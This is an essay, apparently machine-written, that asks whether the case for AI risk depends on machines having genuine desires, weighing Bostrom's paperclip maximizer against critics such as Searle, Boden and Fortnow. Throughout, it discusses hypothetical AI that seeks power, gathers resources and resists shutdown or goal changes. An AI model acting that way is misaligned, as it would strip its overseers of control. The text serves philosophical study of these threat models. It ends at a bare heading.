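# Whether the case for AI risk needs AI systems to have genuine desires

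## The paperclip maximizer and the idea that wanting aims at the good

The paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2003, is an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has become the standard example of how a very capable machine could do enormous harm without malice. According to an old view in philosophy, to want a thing is to see something good in it. If that view is right, it is not obvious that a machine could want paperclips for their own sake. This may affect the argument that advanced AI could seek power and cause a catastrophe, or only the words we use to describe the machine.

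In the original paperclip story, from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in the goal system of a superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The machine ends up with paperclip production as its top goal. It turns first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. It resists because it ranks its options by how many paperclips they lead to, and a machine with a different goal would make fewer, so changing the goal ranks very low. Bostrom limits this reasoning to systems with a clearly identified top goal, which human beings, with their many competing drives, may not have.

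### Two theses about goals

Nine years later, in *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) drew two general claims from cases like this one. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ...". A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, and the thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The "more or less" allows for exceptions, since a very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

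In the thesis, Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, for "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which doesn't include wisdom or good judgment about ends. The thesis is a claim about what is possible, not a prediction that anyone will build a paperclip maximizer, although Bostrom does think that such a simple goal would be easier to build into a machine than humanlike values.

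The instrumental convergence thesis predicts that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain means because, Bostrom argues, those means are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He discusses survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. A machine can't make paperclips while it is switched off, and it can make more of them with more matter and energy. Modest goals are not clearly safe either. If the goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, the machine could use further resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the machine has no reason to stop if using resources has no downside for it and no other action is expected to achieve more. Power-seeking is the usual umbrella term for gaining or keeping resources,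 options or control because they are useful for many ends.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) distinguishes the claim that certain things would raise the chance of an agent's goal being achieved from the claim that agents will in fact pursue those things. Thorstad, a philosopher and a critic of the risk argument, observes that money would help with many of his own goals, but that he would still not rob a bank because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. Desire might matter in the step from the first claim to the second. Resources are useful for making paperclips whatever is going on inside the machine, but whether the machine pursues them depends on how it is moved to act.

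### The risk argument

Neither thesis says that AI is dangerous. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains what else the argument needs, and his account comes to roughly this:

1. Power is useful for almost any final goal, so capable agents tend by default to pursue it (instrumental convergence).
2. High intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power (orthogonality).
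3. It is hard to give a machine the goals its designers intend, or at least hard to know before its release that they have succeeded.
4. So nobody should be extremely confident, before releasing a highly capable agent, that it will not seek power.
5. An agent with superhuman abilities that seeks power could disempower or destroy humanity.
6. So building such agents carries a risk of catastrophe.

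Orthogonality has a fairly modest role in this list, which is to answer the objection that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to have decent goals.

The best-known long treatment, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), presents the case as a forecast. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and there will be strong incentives to do so. Building agents with the intended goals will be much harder than building faulty ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the faulty ones will seek power over humans, the problem will grow until humanity loses all control, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

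Both versions face doubts that would remain even if machines had desires just like ours. Thorstad objects that nobody has shown that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Tarsney himself defends only part of step 1 and says he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

Neither version has a premise about desire as such, but discussions of them are full of the language of desire. Tarsney describes the alignment problem, the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, as making sure that artificial agents "want what we want them to want". A theory of desire has little bearing on the argument if "want" is only a convenient word for whatever steers the machine, but if the word is meant literally, we need to know what wanting is.

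### Two families of theories of desire

On the simplest theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls this action-based approach the most widely held one. But the simplest version implies that a woman with a tendency to stutter desires to stutter. Its defenders therefore usually add belief, so that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Someone who wants a mango will go to the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are.

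Software can meet a condition like that. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply it to language agents, programs that combine a language model with a memory and a planning routine. One such agent lived in a simulated town, and its written description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and included their answers in the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agent has desires on any viable theory that defines desire only by dispositions of this sort. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) starts from a related definition, on which a desire is a representation of a state to be achieved, and also finds good reason to say that many AI systems have desires. On either account the paperclip maximizer wants paperclips, so the objection from desire does not arise.

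The rival family of theories ties desire to the good. On one version, to desire something is to believe that it is good. On another, it is for the thing to appear good, much as a stick in water appears bent whatever one believes about it. The general thesis behind these theories, called the guise of the good, is that whatever an agent desires or intentionally pursues appears to it as good in some way. Orsi, in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, adds that the agent must want the thing because it seems good, so it is not enough to want something that also happens to seem good.

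"Good" here does not mean morally good. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, notes that a psychopath is therefore no counterexample, since he may see good in what he does without seeing anything moral in it. On Tenenbaum's account, the main reason for holding the thesis is that we explain what someone did on purpose by showing what good they saw in doing it. Where we can find no such good, as Elizabeth Anscombe argued, the supposed want is hard to understand as a want at all. Must (2023), in *The Guise of the Good*, a notice of Orsi's history of the idea, traces the idea from Socrates through Aristotle and Aquinas to Kant, who called it "the old formula of the Schools", and lists Nietzsche among those who rejected it.

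The idea that wanting aims at the good has faced more criticism recently. Bernard Williams objected that going from wanting something to calling it good always takes an extra step, which a person may not take. Animals are also a puzzle for the idea, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, rats seem to want to get away from cats but do not seem to represent anything as good. That puzzle bears on machines too, because a rat's flight from a cat is flexible and effective whatever we call the state behind it.

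### A drive without a point

The standard example of being motivated to do something without seeing any good in it comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn. He imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He does not do this to hear music, news or anything else, and he sees no point in a radio's being on.

This is a bare drive: a disposition to bring something about without seeing anything good in it. It need not be stupid or mechanical. Smithies and Weiss discuss the case at length in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, and they stipulate that the man's behavior depends on his beliefs and his other desires. He will go into a room if he thinks there are radios inside, but not if he thinks they are wired with explosives. So he passes the belief-based test for desire but fails the guise-of-the-good test.

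Quinn was sure that the state gives the man no reason to turn on radios, but he left open whether to call it a desire. Smithies and Weiss deny that it is one, but they do so because the man feels no attraction, rather than because he doesn't think radios are good. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report a similar distinction from Chris Heathwood's work on wellbeing, between wanting something in a merely behavioral sense and finding it genuinely appealing. One can therefore take seriously the difference between a drive and a fuller kind of wanting without accepting the guise of the good, which adds a particular account of that difference. On that account, a genuine desire, in the sense that matters for the paperclip case, is one in which the agent sees something good in what it wants.

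The paperclip maximizer looks a lot like the radio man with vastly greater abilities, except that it has only one goal. The radio man's other desires keep him out of the room with the explosives, but nothing else in the maximizer would restrain its drive to make paperclips.

### The objection, and where it is open to dispute

With these pieces in place, the objection runs as follows:

1. To desire something, an agent must see it as good in some way.
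2. The paperclip maximizer sees nothing good in paperclips.
3. So it does not desire paperclips. It has only a bare drive to produce them.
4. So the orthogonality thesis fails for desires: there are ends that an agent cannot genuinely desire, however intelligent it is.
5. So the argument for AI risk loses force.

One can reject step 1 by holding an action-based theory of desire. One can also question step 2. Hobbes thought that people simply call whatever they desire good, and if that is all "good" means, the maximizer sees paperclips as good simply by pursuing them. But most of the dispute is about steps 4 and 5, so suppose we grant the first three.

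Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone. Orthogonality is a claim about possible agents, so one machine that sees nothing good in paperclips does not refute it. The objector needs the much stronger claim that no agent could see paperclips as good in themselves. Step 4 also takes "final goal" to mean "object of genuine desire", but Bostrom explicitly allowed for an intelligent "optimization process" with nothing in it that we would recognize as a desire. Step 5 assumes that the risk argument needs the version of orthogonality that step 4 rejects. If a weaker thesis about drives is enough to show that we can't count on intelligence to bring decent goals with it, the objection could be right about desire without reducing the danger.

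There are four main positions on whether an AI system needs real desires to be dangerous. The first is that it does, because a system that wants nothing has no reason to acquire power. The second is that a system that reliably reaches an outcome from many starting points and around obstacles will tend to gather power on the way, and that it need not "want" power in a human sense, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts it. Others, including Müller and Cannon in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), hold that an intelligence general enough to escape human control could also reflect on its goals and revise them, so that flexible pursuit of an end brings with it some grasp of what is worth pursuing. The fourth position is that the risk depends on whether a machine keeps pursuing the same goal over time and across situations, regardless of whether it sees any good in that goal.

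## The view that a machine without real desires is no threat

Many people who doubt that AI will seize power think that a machine can't want power, or anything else. Slate's *The Philosophical Argument Against Artificial Intelligence Killing Us All* (2016) said, "Without wanting, there's no impetus to do anything." The article's example was AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, which had just beaten a champion. AlphaGo took no pleasure in winning and had no idea that it was playing a game, but it still won, and Go is a game about surrounding territory. So anyone who holds this view has to explain what a machine lacks when it lacks desire, and why such a machine wouldn't gather power as efficiently as AlphaGo gathered territory.

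The view's best-known defenders have said much more about the first of these than about the second. They agree that today's computers have no desires, but for different reasons, and each reason would not apply to a different kind of future machine.

### Consciousness

The philosopher John Searle reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books in October 2014, under the title "What Your Computer Can't Know". He grants that for many purposes only behavior matters. If a computer can fly a plane or win at chess, it makes no difference whether it is conscious. But he thinks consciousness does matter to the fear of a hostile superintelligence, because that fear is about motives. If we are worried about malice, he writes, "it is important that the malicious motivation should be real", and he adds, "Without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real." *Brooks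 and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, quotes the passage.

Taken narrowly, that is a point about malice, which the paperclip maximizer doesn't have. But Searle draws the wider conclusion that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". On that view, they could no more prefer paperclips than hate people.

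This view rests on Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out. Searle imagines an English speaker who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and instructions for manipulating them. By following the instructions, the person can give sensible answers to questions in Chinese without understanding a word. Searle argues that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. He also argues that Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, did not literally play chess because it was aware of nothing, whereas Kasparov had to be aware that he was playing chess and that a knight was threatening his queen.

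Searle distinguishes things that exist whatever anyone thinks, such as mountains, from things that exist only because of people's attitudes, such as money. According to The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he places the computation that machines do in the second group. A computer's "goal" would then be our way of describing the machine, so the machine would have no intention of its own to destroy anyone.

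Searle's argument does not rule out a machine with motives. He points out that a computer model of a heart pumps no blood, but an artificial heart does, because it duplicates what a real heart can do. Similarly, somebody might one day build a device that duplicates the brain's power to produce consciousness. Searle says that doing so requires remembering that "what matters are the inner mental processes, not the external behavior". *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes this remark in order to reject it. If someone did build such a device, Searle's argument would offer no reassurance about it.

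The argument may also not apply to every computer. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, agrees with Searle but notes that Searle doesn't directly address the idea that consciousness arises once information-processing is complex enough. Levine answers that a mouse can feel fear and desire while his laptop can't, which suggests that consciousness is something other than advanced processing. That is a fair point about laptops, but it doesn't identify the missing ingredient or show whether some later computer might have it. A commenter in *Searle vs Bostrom crucial considerations for EA AI work*, an online discussion of the review, similarly objects that Searle compares human thought with a spell-checking program and draws a conclusion about every possible computer. Häggström, in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, replies that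 even if that conclusion is right, an imitation desire to wipe out humanity would be no safer than a real one.

### Needs, and a body that can fail

People often asked the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden whether robots would take over. In *Robot says*, a 2018 essay for the magazine Aeon, she answered that "they certainly won't want to", a line quoted in The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025). The essay starts from a Henry James character, John Marcher, who believes all his life that something sets him apart from other people. He finds out very late that nobody has ever really mattered to him, not even the friend he has treated considerately for years. Boden comments that this sets Marcher apart from other humans, but not from AI systems, "for which nothing matters".

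Marcher is a good example because his indifference doesn't show in his behavior. Boden's claim is also about what lies behind behavior, and she holds that machines have no needs. As the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won’t take over the world because of their lack of emotions* summarizes her case, living things must find food, warmth and sleep to survive, and they have hormones and other bodily mechanisms that serve those needs. A computer gets its goals from people and feels no satisfaction when it reaches them.

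In an interview later that year, *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence*, Boden (2018) gave two reasons why robots would not take over. They wouldn't be intelligent enough, and they wouldn't want to: "They don't want anything, they do what they are designed to do." The first reason is weaker now. Her example was that programs couldn't see what was special about David Beckham's goal from inside his own half and find the words for it. Language models can now find the words easily, so the argument depends more on the second reason.

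The philosophy blog Conscious Entities agrees with Boden that no computer of the time had anything quite like human motivation, but finds no convincing explanation in her lecture of why computers couldn't have it. The blog observes that she seems to rely largely on social life, yet a child who somehow grew up alone would surely still have motives. One of the blog's readers describes a robot vacuum cleaner that looks for a power outlet when its battery runs low, and calls this exactly analogous to hunger. Boden would presumably answer that the vacuum cleaner doesn't mind running down. But then her argument depends on the machine's lack of feeling rather than its lack of needs, which brings her much closer to Searle.

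The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo has a better answer to the vacuum cleaner example. He works in the enactive approach, which Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* explains using the living cell. A cell constantly makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from everything else. Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that making these parts conflicts with staying separate, because the cell must be open to its surroundings to take in matter and energy but must close itself off to remain a distinct thing. It survives by regulating what crosses the membrane according to its own condition and what is outside. Things around the cell are therefore good or bad for it, even though it has no brain.

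For an AI to care about its survival, Di Paolo says, "It would have to have a body". He means an organization in which each part depends on the others, all of them depend on exchanges with the outside, and any of these dependencies may fail. Such a system has a stake in getting things right, "So it intrinsically cares." A cell that stops regulating itself falls apart, whereas a vacuum cleaner with a flat battery is still a vacuum cleaner, and its owner can charge it next week. Language models are like the vacuum cleaner in this respect. Saying the wrong words would damage a chatbot that was organized like a living thing, but nothing a current chatbot says affects whether it holds together.

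Di Paolo can imagine a machine that would qualify as having real desires. Its skills would fade unless it used them, but using them could make it overheat, so it would have to balance its abilities against its temperature and energy. It might ask to put off a task until the next day. When he taught at Sussex, he used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably refuse to go to Mars.

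On this account, a machine with real desires would serve people poorly, and companies would have little commercial reason to build one. The Quanta essay concedes that such a machine might want to take over the world, though it might equally want to talk only about the weather. The essay also treats Di Paolo's view as refuting the claim that any capable agent will come to value survival as a subgoal, but that dispute is about power-seeking more than desire.

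### Following instructions

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow denies that machines have desires, for a reason that doesn't depend on feelings or bodies. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. Fortnow finds a subtle argument in their third chapter, that we can reason about an AI as though it had desires even if it has none. He complains that the later chapters treat the AI as actually having preferences and acting in its own interest.

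Fortnow thinks of computing in terms of the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols according to a fixed set of simple rules. It has no wants, and "all it does is follow its instructions". He anticipates the objection that modern AI is far too complicated for this description, and answers it with Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can work out from a program's code any interesting fact about what the program computes. Simple instructions can produce behavior that nobody can foresee, so our failure to understand a program is no sign that it has desires. If an AI seems to pursue goals, that is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency".

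The warning about complexity is sound, but the main argument would also wrongly imply that people want nothing, since a brain cell only follows the laws of chemistry. Readers of the post raised much the same objection. One asked whether brains do anything fundamentally different from computation, and another suggested that following instructions at a low level might amount to agency at a higher one. Fortnow could stress the word "independent" and say that a computer's goals come from someone else. But people don't choose their genes or upbringing either, and we don't usually conclude that a hungry person has no desire to eat. To distinguish the computer from the brain, he would need to add a requirement like consciousness, as Searle does, or a body, as Di Paolo does.

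These writers agree that today's machines lack real desires, but they disagree deeply about what desire is, so their arguments don't simply add up to a stronger case. A conscious computer with no body would pass Searle's test but fail Di Paolo's. A bacterium has what Di Paolo's approach counts as a rudimentary form of agency, but few people would call it conscious. If engineers built Di Paolo's overheating robot and ran it on ordinary software, Fortnow's argument would still imply that it wanted nothing. Someone worried about future machines therefore can't rely on all of these writers at once.

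### The objection from reasons

None of these writers appeals to the guise of the good. Those who conclude that there will be no takeover argue that the machine has no motive and so will not act. Quinn's radio man shows what is wrong with this argument, because he has plenty of impetus to act even though he sees no point in what he does and, according to Quinn, has no reason to do it.

"Reason" here means a consideration that counts in favor of doing something, as opposed to a cause. Ice on the road may be the reason a car skidded, but only in the sense that it caused the skid.

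Bostrom uses the word "reason" when he predicts that machines will seek power. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that MIRI quotes, he writes that a superintelligence whose final goal was to make paperclips, or to calculate the decimals of pi, "would have a convergent instrumental reason, in many situations" to acquire unlimited resources and to remove threats to itself. An instrumental reason is a reason to do one thing because it leads to another, and it seems to require a reason for the other thing. For example, the fact that a train goes to Leeds gives a woman a reason to board it only if she has a reason to be in Leeds, such as a funeral.

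Now suppose that the radio man sees a radio on a high shelf. A ladder would help him reach it. But if he has no reason to turn the radio on, he has no reason to fetch the ladder, to buy a second ladder in case the first one breaks, or to stop his family from locking the ladders away. The paperclip maximizer's mines and power stations are its ladders, and so is its resistance to being switched off. Set out in steps, the objection is this:

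1. An agent has an instrumental reason to take a means only if it has a reason to pursue the end.
2. An agent that sees nothing good in an end, and has only a bare drive towards it, has no reason to pursue it.
3. The paperclip maximizer has only a bare drive to make paperclips.
4. So it has no reason to make paperclips, and no instrumental reason to gather resources, protect itself or keep its goal unchanged.
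5. Bostrom's prediction that it will seek power assumes that it has such instrumental reasons.
6. So the prediction has no support in the case of this machine.

The objection from reasons is a more serious challenge than the one that starts from the orthogonality thesis, which has only a modest role in the case for AI risk. It challenges instrumental convergence, and without that the case doesn't explain why a machine with a harmless-sounding goal would come into conflict with us. It also makes fewer assumptions about minds, because it could apply even to a conscious machine with a fragile body to look after, if that machine saw nothing good in paperclips.

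Even a maximizer that noticed it had no reason for what it was doing would have no more reason to stop than to carry on. High intelligence may seem to help the objector, since we would expect a very intelligent agent to be good at recognizing reasons and so to notice when it has none. A clear-headed radio man would probably regard his urge as a nuisance and try to get rid of it. But he would do so because the urge interferes with other things he cares about, and the maximizer cares about nothing else.

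The objection is also narrower than the views of Searle or Fortnow, because it applies only to ends in which the machine sees no good. If a machine saw something good in curing diseases, or in the greatness of the country that built it, it would have a reason to pursue that end and an instrumental reason to acquire whatever would help, including power. So even if every step of the objection is correct, it doesn't rule out danger from a machine that takes an attractive goal too far.

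The fifth step is probably the weakest, since a drive that gives a machine no reason to take the means might still cause it to take them. To defend that step, the objector has to show that Bostrom's prediction is about what the machine has reason to do, not just what it will do.

### The dangers they still accept

None of these writers says that AI is harmless. Searle denies only that computers will rise up "all by themselves". He finds it easy to imagine robots "programmed by a conscious mind to kill every recognizable human in sight". Levine concludes that we should worry about the evil that people do, with or without computers. Fortnow fears "malicious misuse or misplaced trust". He considers both serious but thinks we can work on them while the technology continues to develop.

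Boden had the longest list of worries. The abstract of her 2015 talk *Human-level AI* named unemployment, computer companions and autonomous robots, some of them military. By 2018 she was also concerned about the large sums that the United States, Russia and China were putting into military AI, and about "very nasty social disruption" if people lost their work. She said she did not envy her grandchildren. One of her worries follows directly from her view of machines. In a passage of her Aeon essay quoted in Velcro City's *Cold equations in the care vacuum*, she argues that a computer that looks after people can't care about them, so relying too much on such "carers" would betray those people's dignity.

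The Quanta Magazine essay's account of what else might go wrong comes from Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, not from Di Paolo. She is just as skeptical about machines that want to survive, but she fears that people are using AI to flood the world with fake information and trusting it with jobs it can't do. She adds that AI systems let loose with access to someone's bank account could have "catastrophic effects" even if they're "just role-playing".

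In most of these cases a person misuses the machine or relies on it too much, but in Mitchell's last example the system does the damage by acting on its own, without any real motive. Boden made a similar concession in her interview. Immediately after saying that robots want nothing, she added that in trying to solve the problems we give them, "they might come up with solutions which don't suit us". Conscious Entities gives the example of a self-driving car that might pursue its goal of not hitting other vehicles by forcing everyone else off the road. Bostrom's programmers also gave their machine a problem, and it found a solution that suited nobody. Boden thought the machines would not be clever enough for this to end in a takeover, but that is her first reason for confidence, which is about intelligence and does not depend on her view of desire.

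## The view that steering towards an outcome is enough

Boden thought that robots want nothing, but she allowed that they might come up with solutions that don't suit us. For many people who fear an AI takeover, that possibility is most of the case for worrying. They think a machine is dangerous if it is good at steering events towards an outcome that is bad for us, and that whether it also wants the outcome makes no difference to what it will do. Bostrom built this view into the orthogonality thesis in 2012, partly through his choice of words, so philosophers' objections did not force its supporters into it.

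### Skill without good sense

Bostrom avoided saying that any level of rationality can go with any final goal, because some philosophers use "rationality" to cover having sensible ends as well as finding good means. His example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference. The man cares about his future pleasures and pains as other people do, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He minds pain as much as anyone once Tuesday comes, but when he plans ahead, he always prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day.

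Parfit thought it irrational for the man to be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner. He could compare surgeons, find one who operates on Tuesdays without anesthetic, and rearrange a month of meetings to get the appointment and avoid a pinprick on Wednesday. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean this skill at planning. He focuses on it because he wants to predict what different systems would do, and a system with absurd goals could still greatly influence the world.

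But a critic can accept that the Tuesday man is possible and still deny that anything could want paperclips for their own sake. The Tuesday man sees something good in a painless Wednesday, so he has genuine desires with a strange gap in them.

Bostrom goes further when he discusses David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything about what is good and remain unmoved, which is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. If he was wrong, enough intelligence might bring beliefs about the good, and those beliefs might motivate the machine. Bostrom gives three ways in which his thesis could still be true in that case. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override such beliefs. High intelligence might not require having the beliefs at all. Or somebody might build a highly intelligent "optimization process"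 in which nothing clearly works like a human belief or desire.

Only the optimization process completely avoids conflict with the guise of the good. People who accept that doctrine will deny that the maximizer could have a standing desire for paperclips. The optimization process has no desires and is supposed not to need any. But Bostrom adds that it must be possible to make such a system "motivated to pursue any given final goal". We normally use "motivated" for creatures with desires, so his defenders need to explain what it means here.

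### Zombie desires

Bostrom says in a footnote to *Superintelligence* that he makes no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality", meaning states that are really about something. He thinks it could, but the question seems to him irrelevant to the book's concerns. MIRI quotes the footnote in its reply to Searle, whose review of the book doesn't mention it.

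Häggström gives the most detailed argument that the question is irrelevant. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the Chinese room argument is sound and no computer is conscious. Searle has conceded that this argument doesn't rule out a program on a silicon chip that duplicates the complete outward behavior of a human brain. Häggström therefore considers a woman and a computer duplicate of her brain. The woman can form new beliefs and desires, even a desire to wipe out humanity. The duplicate behaves just as she does, so it must contain computational structures that play the same roles as her beliefs and desires. Häggström calls these z-beliefs and z-desires, adapting a term from a 1994 paper by Todd Moody in which "z" stands for "zombie". Unless Searle withdraws his concession, he has to accept that if the woman can form a new desire to wipe out humanity, the duplicate can form a new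 z-desire to do so.

Häggström offers a chess example for readers who find brain duplicates far-fetched. A chess program looks ahead along a line of play and uses a function to assign a value to the final position. It adjusts the function's many parameters by playing many fast games against versions of itself and keeping whatever seems to win. It may end up giving a high value to positions that combine certain pawn structures with both rooks on the c-file. It will then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. The program has formed a z-desire about the rooks in addition to its ultimate z-desire to win. Having z-desires rather than desires doesn't make it easier to beat. "The z prefix is utterly inconsequential," Häggström writes. He asks why, if today's programs can do this, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't form a z-desire to wipe out humanity once it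 understood that people would get in its way.

This argument works well against Searle because he grants the behavior and denies only the inner life. It is less effective against someone who holds the guise of the good. The duplicate is a copy of a woman who sees good in things, so its brain does whatever hers does when something strikes her as good. A critic could say that the duplicate is dangerous because it has z-values as well as z-desires, and that it therefore doesn't show that a machine with neither values nor z-values would be dangerous.

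The chess program is a better example for that dispute, since nothing in it judges that chess is worth winning. But it acts only on a chessboard, and its use of the c-file came from tuning, not from working out who might stop it from winning. A plan against humanity would take far more ability. Häggström has shown that calling a desire fake doesn't make it harmless, but he hasn't shown that fake desires can do everything real ones can.

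### From thermostats to planners

If a system can pursue something without having desires, we need another way to tell which systems have goals. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, suggests that an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, we can assume that ice cream is among its goals. Armstrong would also rather speak of an agent's "efficiency" than its intelligence, because he cares whether it achieves its goals, not how its inner workings resemble ours.

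He calls this definition informal, and it includes too much. A marble ends up at the bottom of a bowl wherever we let go of it, but it doesn't have the goal of getting there, and it stops at the first obstacle. In *Learning to Want*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI "wants" something, in their sense, if it behaves as though it does. It must reliably steer the world towards certain outcomes, anticipate obstacles and adapt when circumstances change, but it needn't have anything like human feelings. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025), a review of the book, quotes their example of the chess engine Stockfish, which defends its pieces, lays traps and wins, and so "we'll describe it as 'wanting' to win".

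Another supplement, *The Road to Wanting*, builds up this behavior in stages. A rock rolling down a mountain shows almost none of it. If the rock kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines, it would start to look as if it wanted to reach the bottom. A thermostat shows slightly more of this behavior than an ordinary rock. In the simplest kind, a strip of two metals bends as the temperature changes, switching on the heater at 70°F or the air conditioner at 74°F. This keeps the house comfortable in most weather. But the thermostat doesn't predict anything, compare possible actions or learn, so if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever.

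Insects are more flexible, though not always by much. In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described a digger wasp that drags a cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes inside to check the burrow, and then comes out to fetch the cricket. While she was inside, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. She dragged it back to the entrance and checked the burrow again, and he reported that he could repeat this forty times. A well-known retelling leaves out his result with another colony of the same species, where a wasp skipped the check after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. She behaved as though she had learned that her usual method wasn't working.

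Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a beaver can do more. If the twigs it picks up are rotten and break, it can expect others that look the same to break too, and look for different ones. A full planner uses a model of the world to predict what various actions would lead to, and searches for actions that lead to a particular outcome. They compare it to a driver who has learned the street map and can work out routes she has never driven, unlike a driver who has only memorized a list of turns.

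They think that evolution kept moving in this direction because each small improvement helped animals deal with more kinds of obstacle. Their explanation doesn't require the animal to see its goal as good at any stage. They can also answer Fortnow's complaint on Computational Complexity that treating computers as agents "substitutes metaphor for mechanism", because a world model and a search through possible actions are mechanisms.

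But animals are poor evidence that the mechanism works without any feeling for the goal, because the best planners evolution has produced are humans, who have plenty of such feelings. Machines are better evidence. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another of the book's supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a promising young chess player who suddenly lost all enjoyment of the game and all ambition would be crippled. Deep Blue never had either, yet in 1996 it offered Kasparov a pawn sacrifice of a kind he had thought no computer would make, and the following year it won their match. The young player needs those feelings because of how human minds work, so it doesn't follow that every mind that plays well needs them. Chess is a narrow domain, though, so this example has the same limit as Häggström's.

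### Which goal is it?

Many people who work on AI use the word "goal" without claiming that the system has genuine desires. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) calls an AI system an agent to the extent that it adapts its behavior as something with beliefs and goals would, and leaves open whether it really has any. The 272 experts consulted for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were divided. One blamed any harm on "human values imprinted into the model" and denied that AI has goals of its own. Another said that even if an AI only simulates language, it could still carry out harmful actions nobody intended, and called that "pursuing a goal".

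A purely behavioral use of the word, however, can leave it unclear which goal a system has. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a definition from MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behavior well by supposing that it does whatever best achieves that goal. A mouse that heads steadily for the cheese in a maze seems to have the goal of getting cheese, unlike one that wanders at random. But we may predict the same path whether we suppose that the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, and whether we suppose that it wants to eat the cheese now or claim it and eat it later. If there is a second mouse, the calculations soon become unmanageable, because what each mouse does may depend on what it expects the other to do. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness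 can't be measured objectively, and that any measure of it reflects only how well a formal model fits a system.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, Christian List is more of a realist. If we can successfully explain a system's behavior in terms of goals, he treats that as evidence that the system really has them, just as the success of explanations in terms of gravity is evidence that gravity exists. But having goals doesn't consist in being explainable this way, much as a driving license is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to.

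Predicting a system's behavior may be enough for the risk argument. Carlsmith uses the term "agentic planning" for using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A system qualifies if it does something close enough to this that we would make the same predictions about it. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game in order to plan its moves, qualifies, while thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling down hills do not. Carlsmith stipulates that any further difference between planning and behaving just like a planner is not "predictively relevant".

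That deals with whether the planning is real, but the trouble with the mouse is about prediction. Two goals can both fit everything a system has done so far and still lead to different behavior when the situation changes, for example when the mouse can claim the only available cheese but not eat it. Bringing back desire wouldn't help, because we would be just as unsure what the mouse desired. To find out what a system will do in a new situation, we have to test it in more situations or look inside it.

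### A planner with a replaceable score

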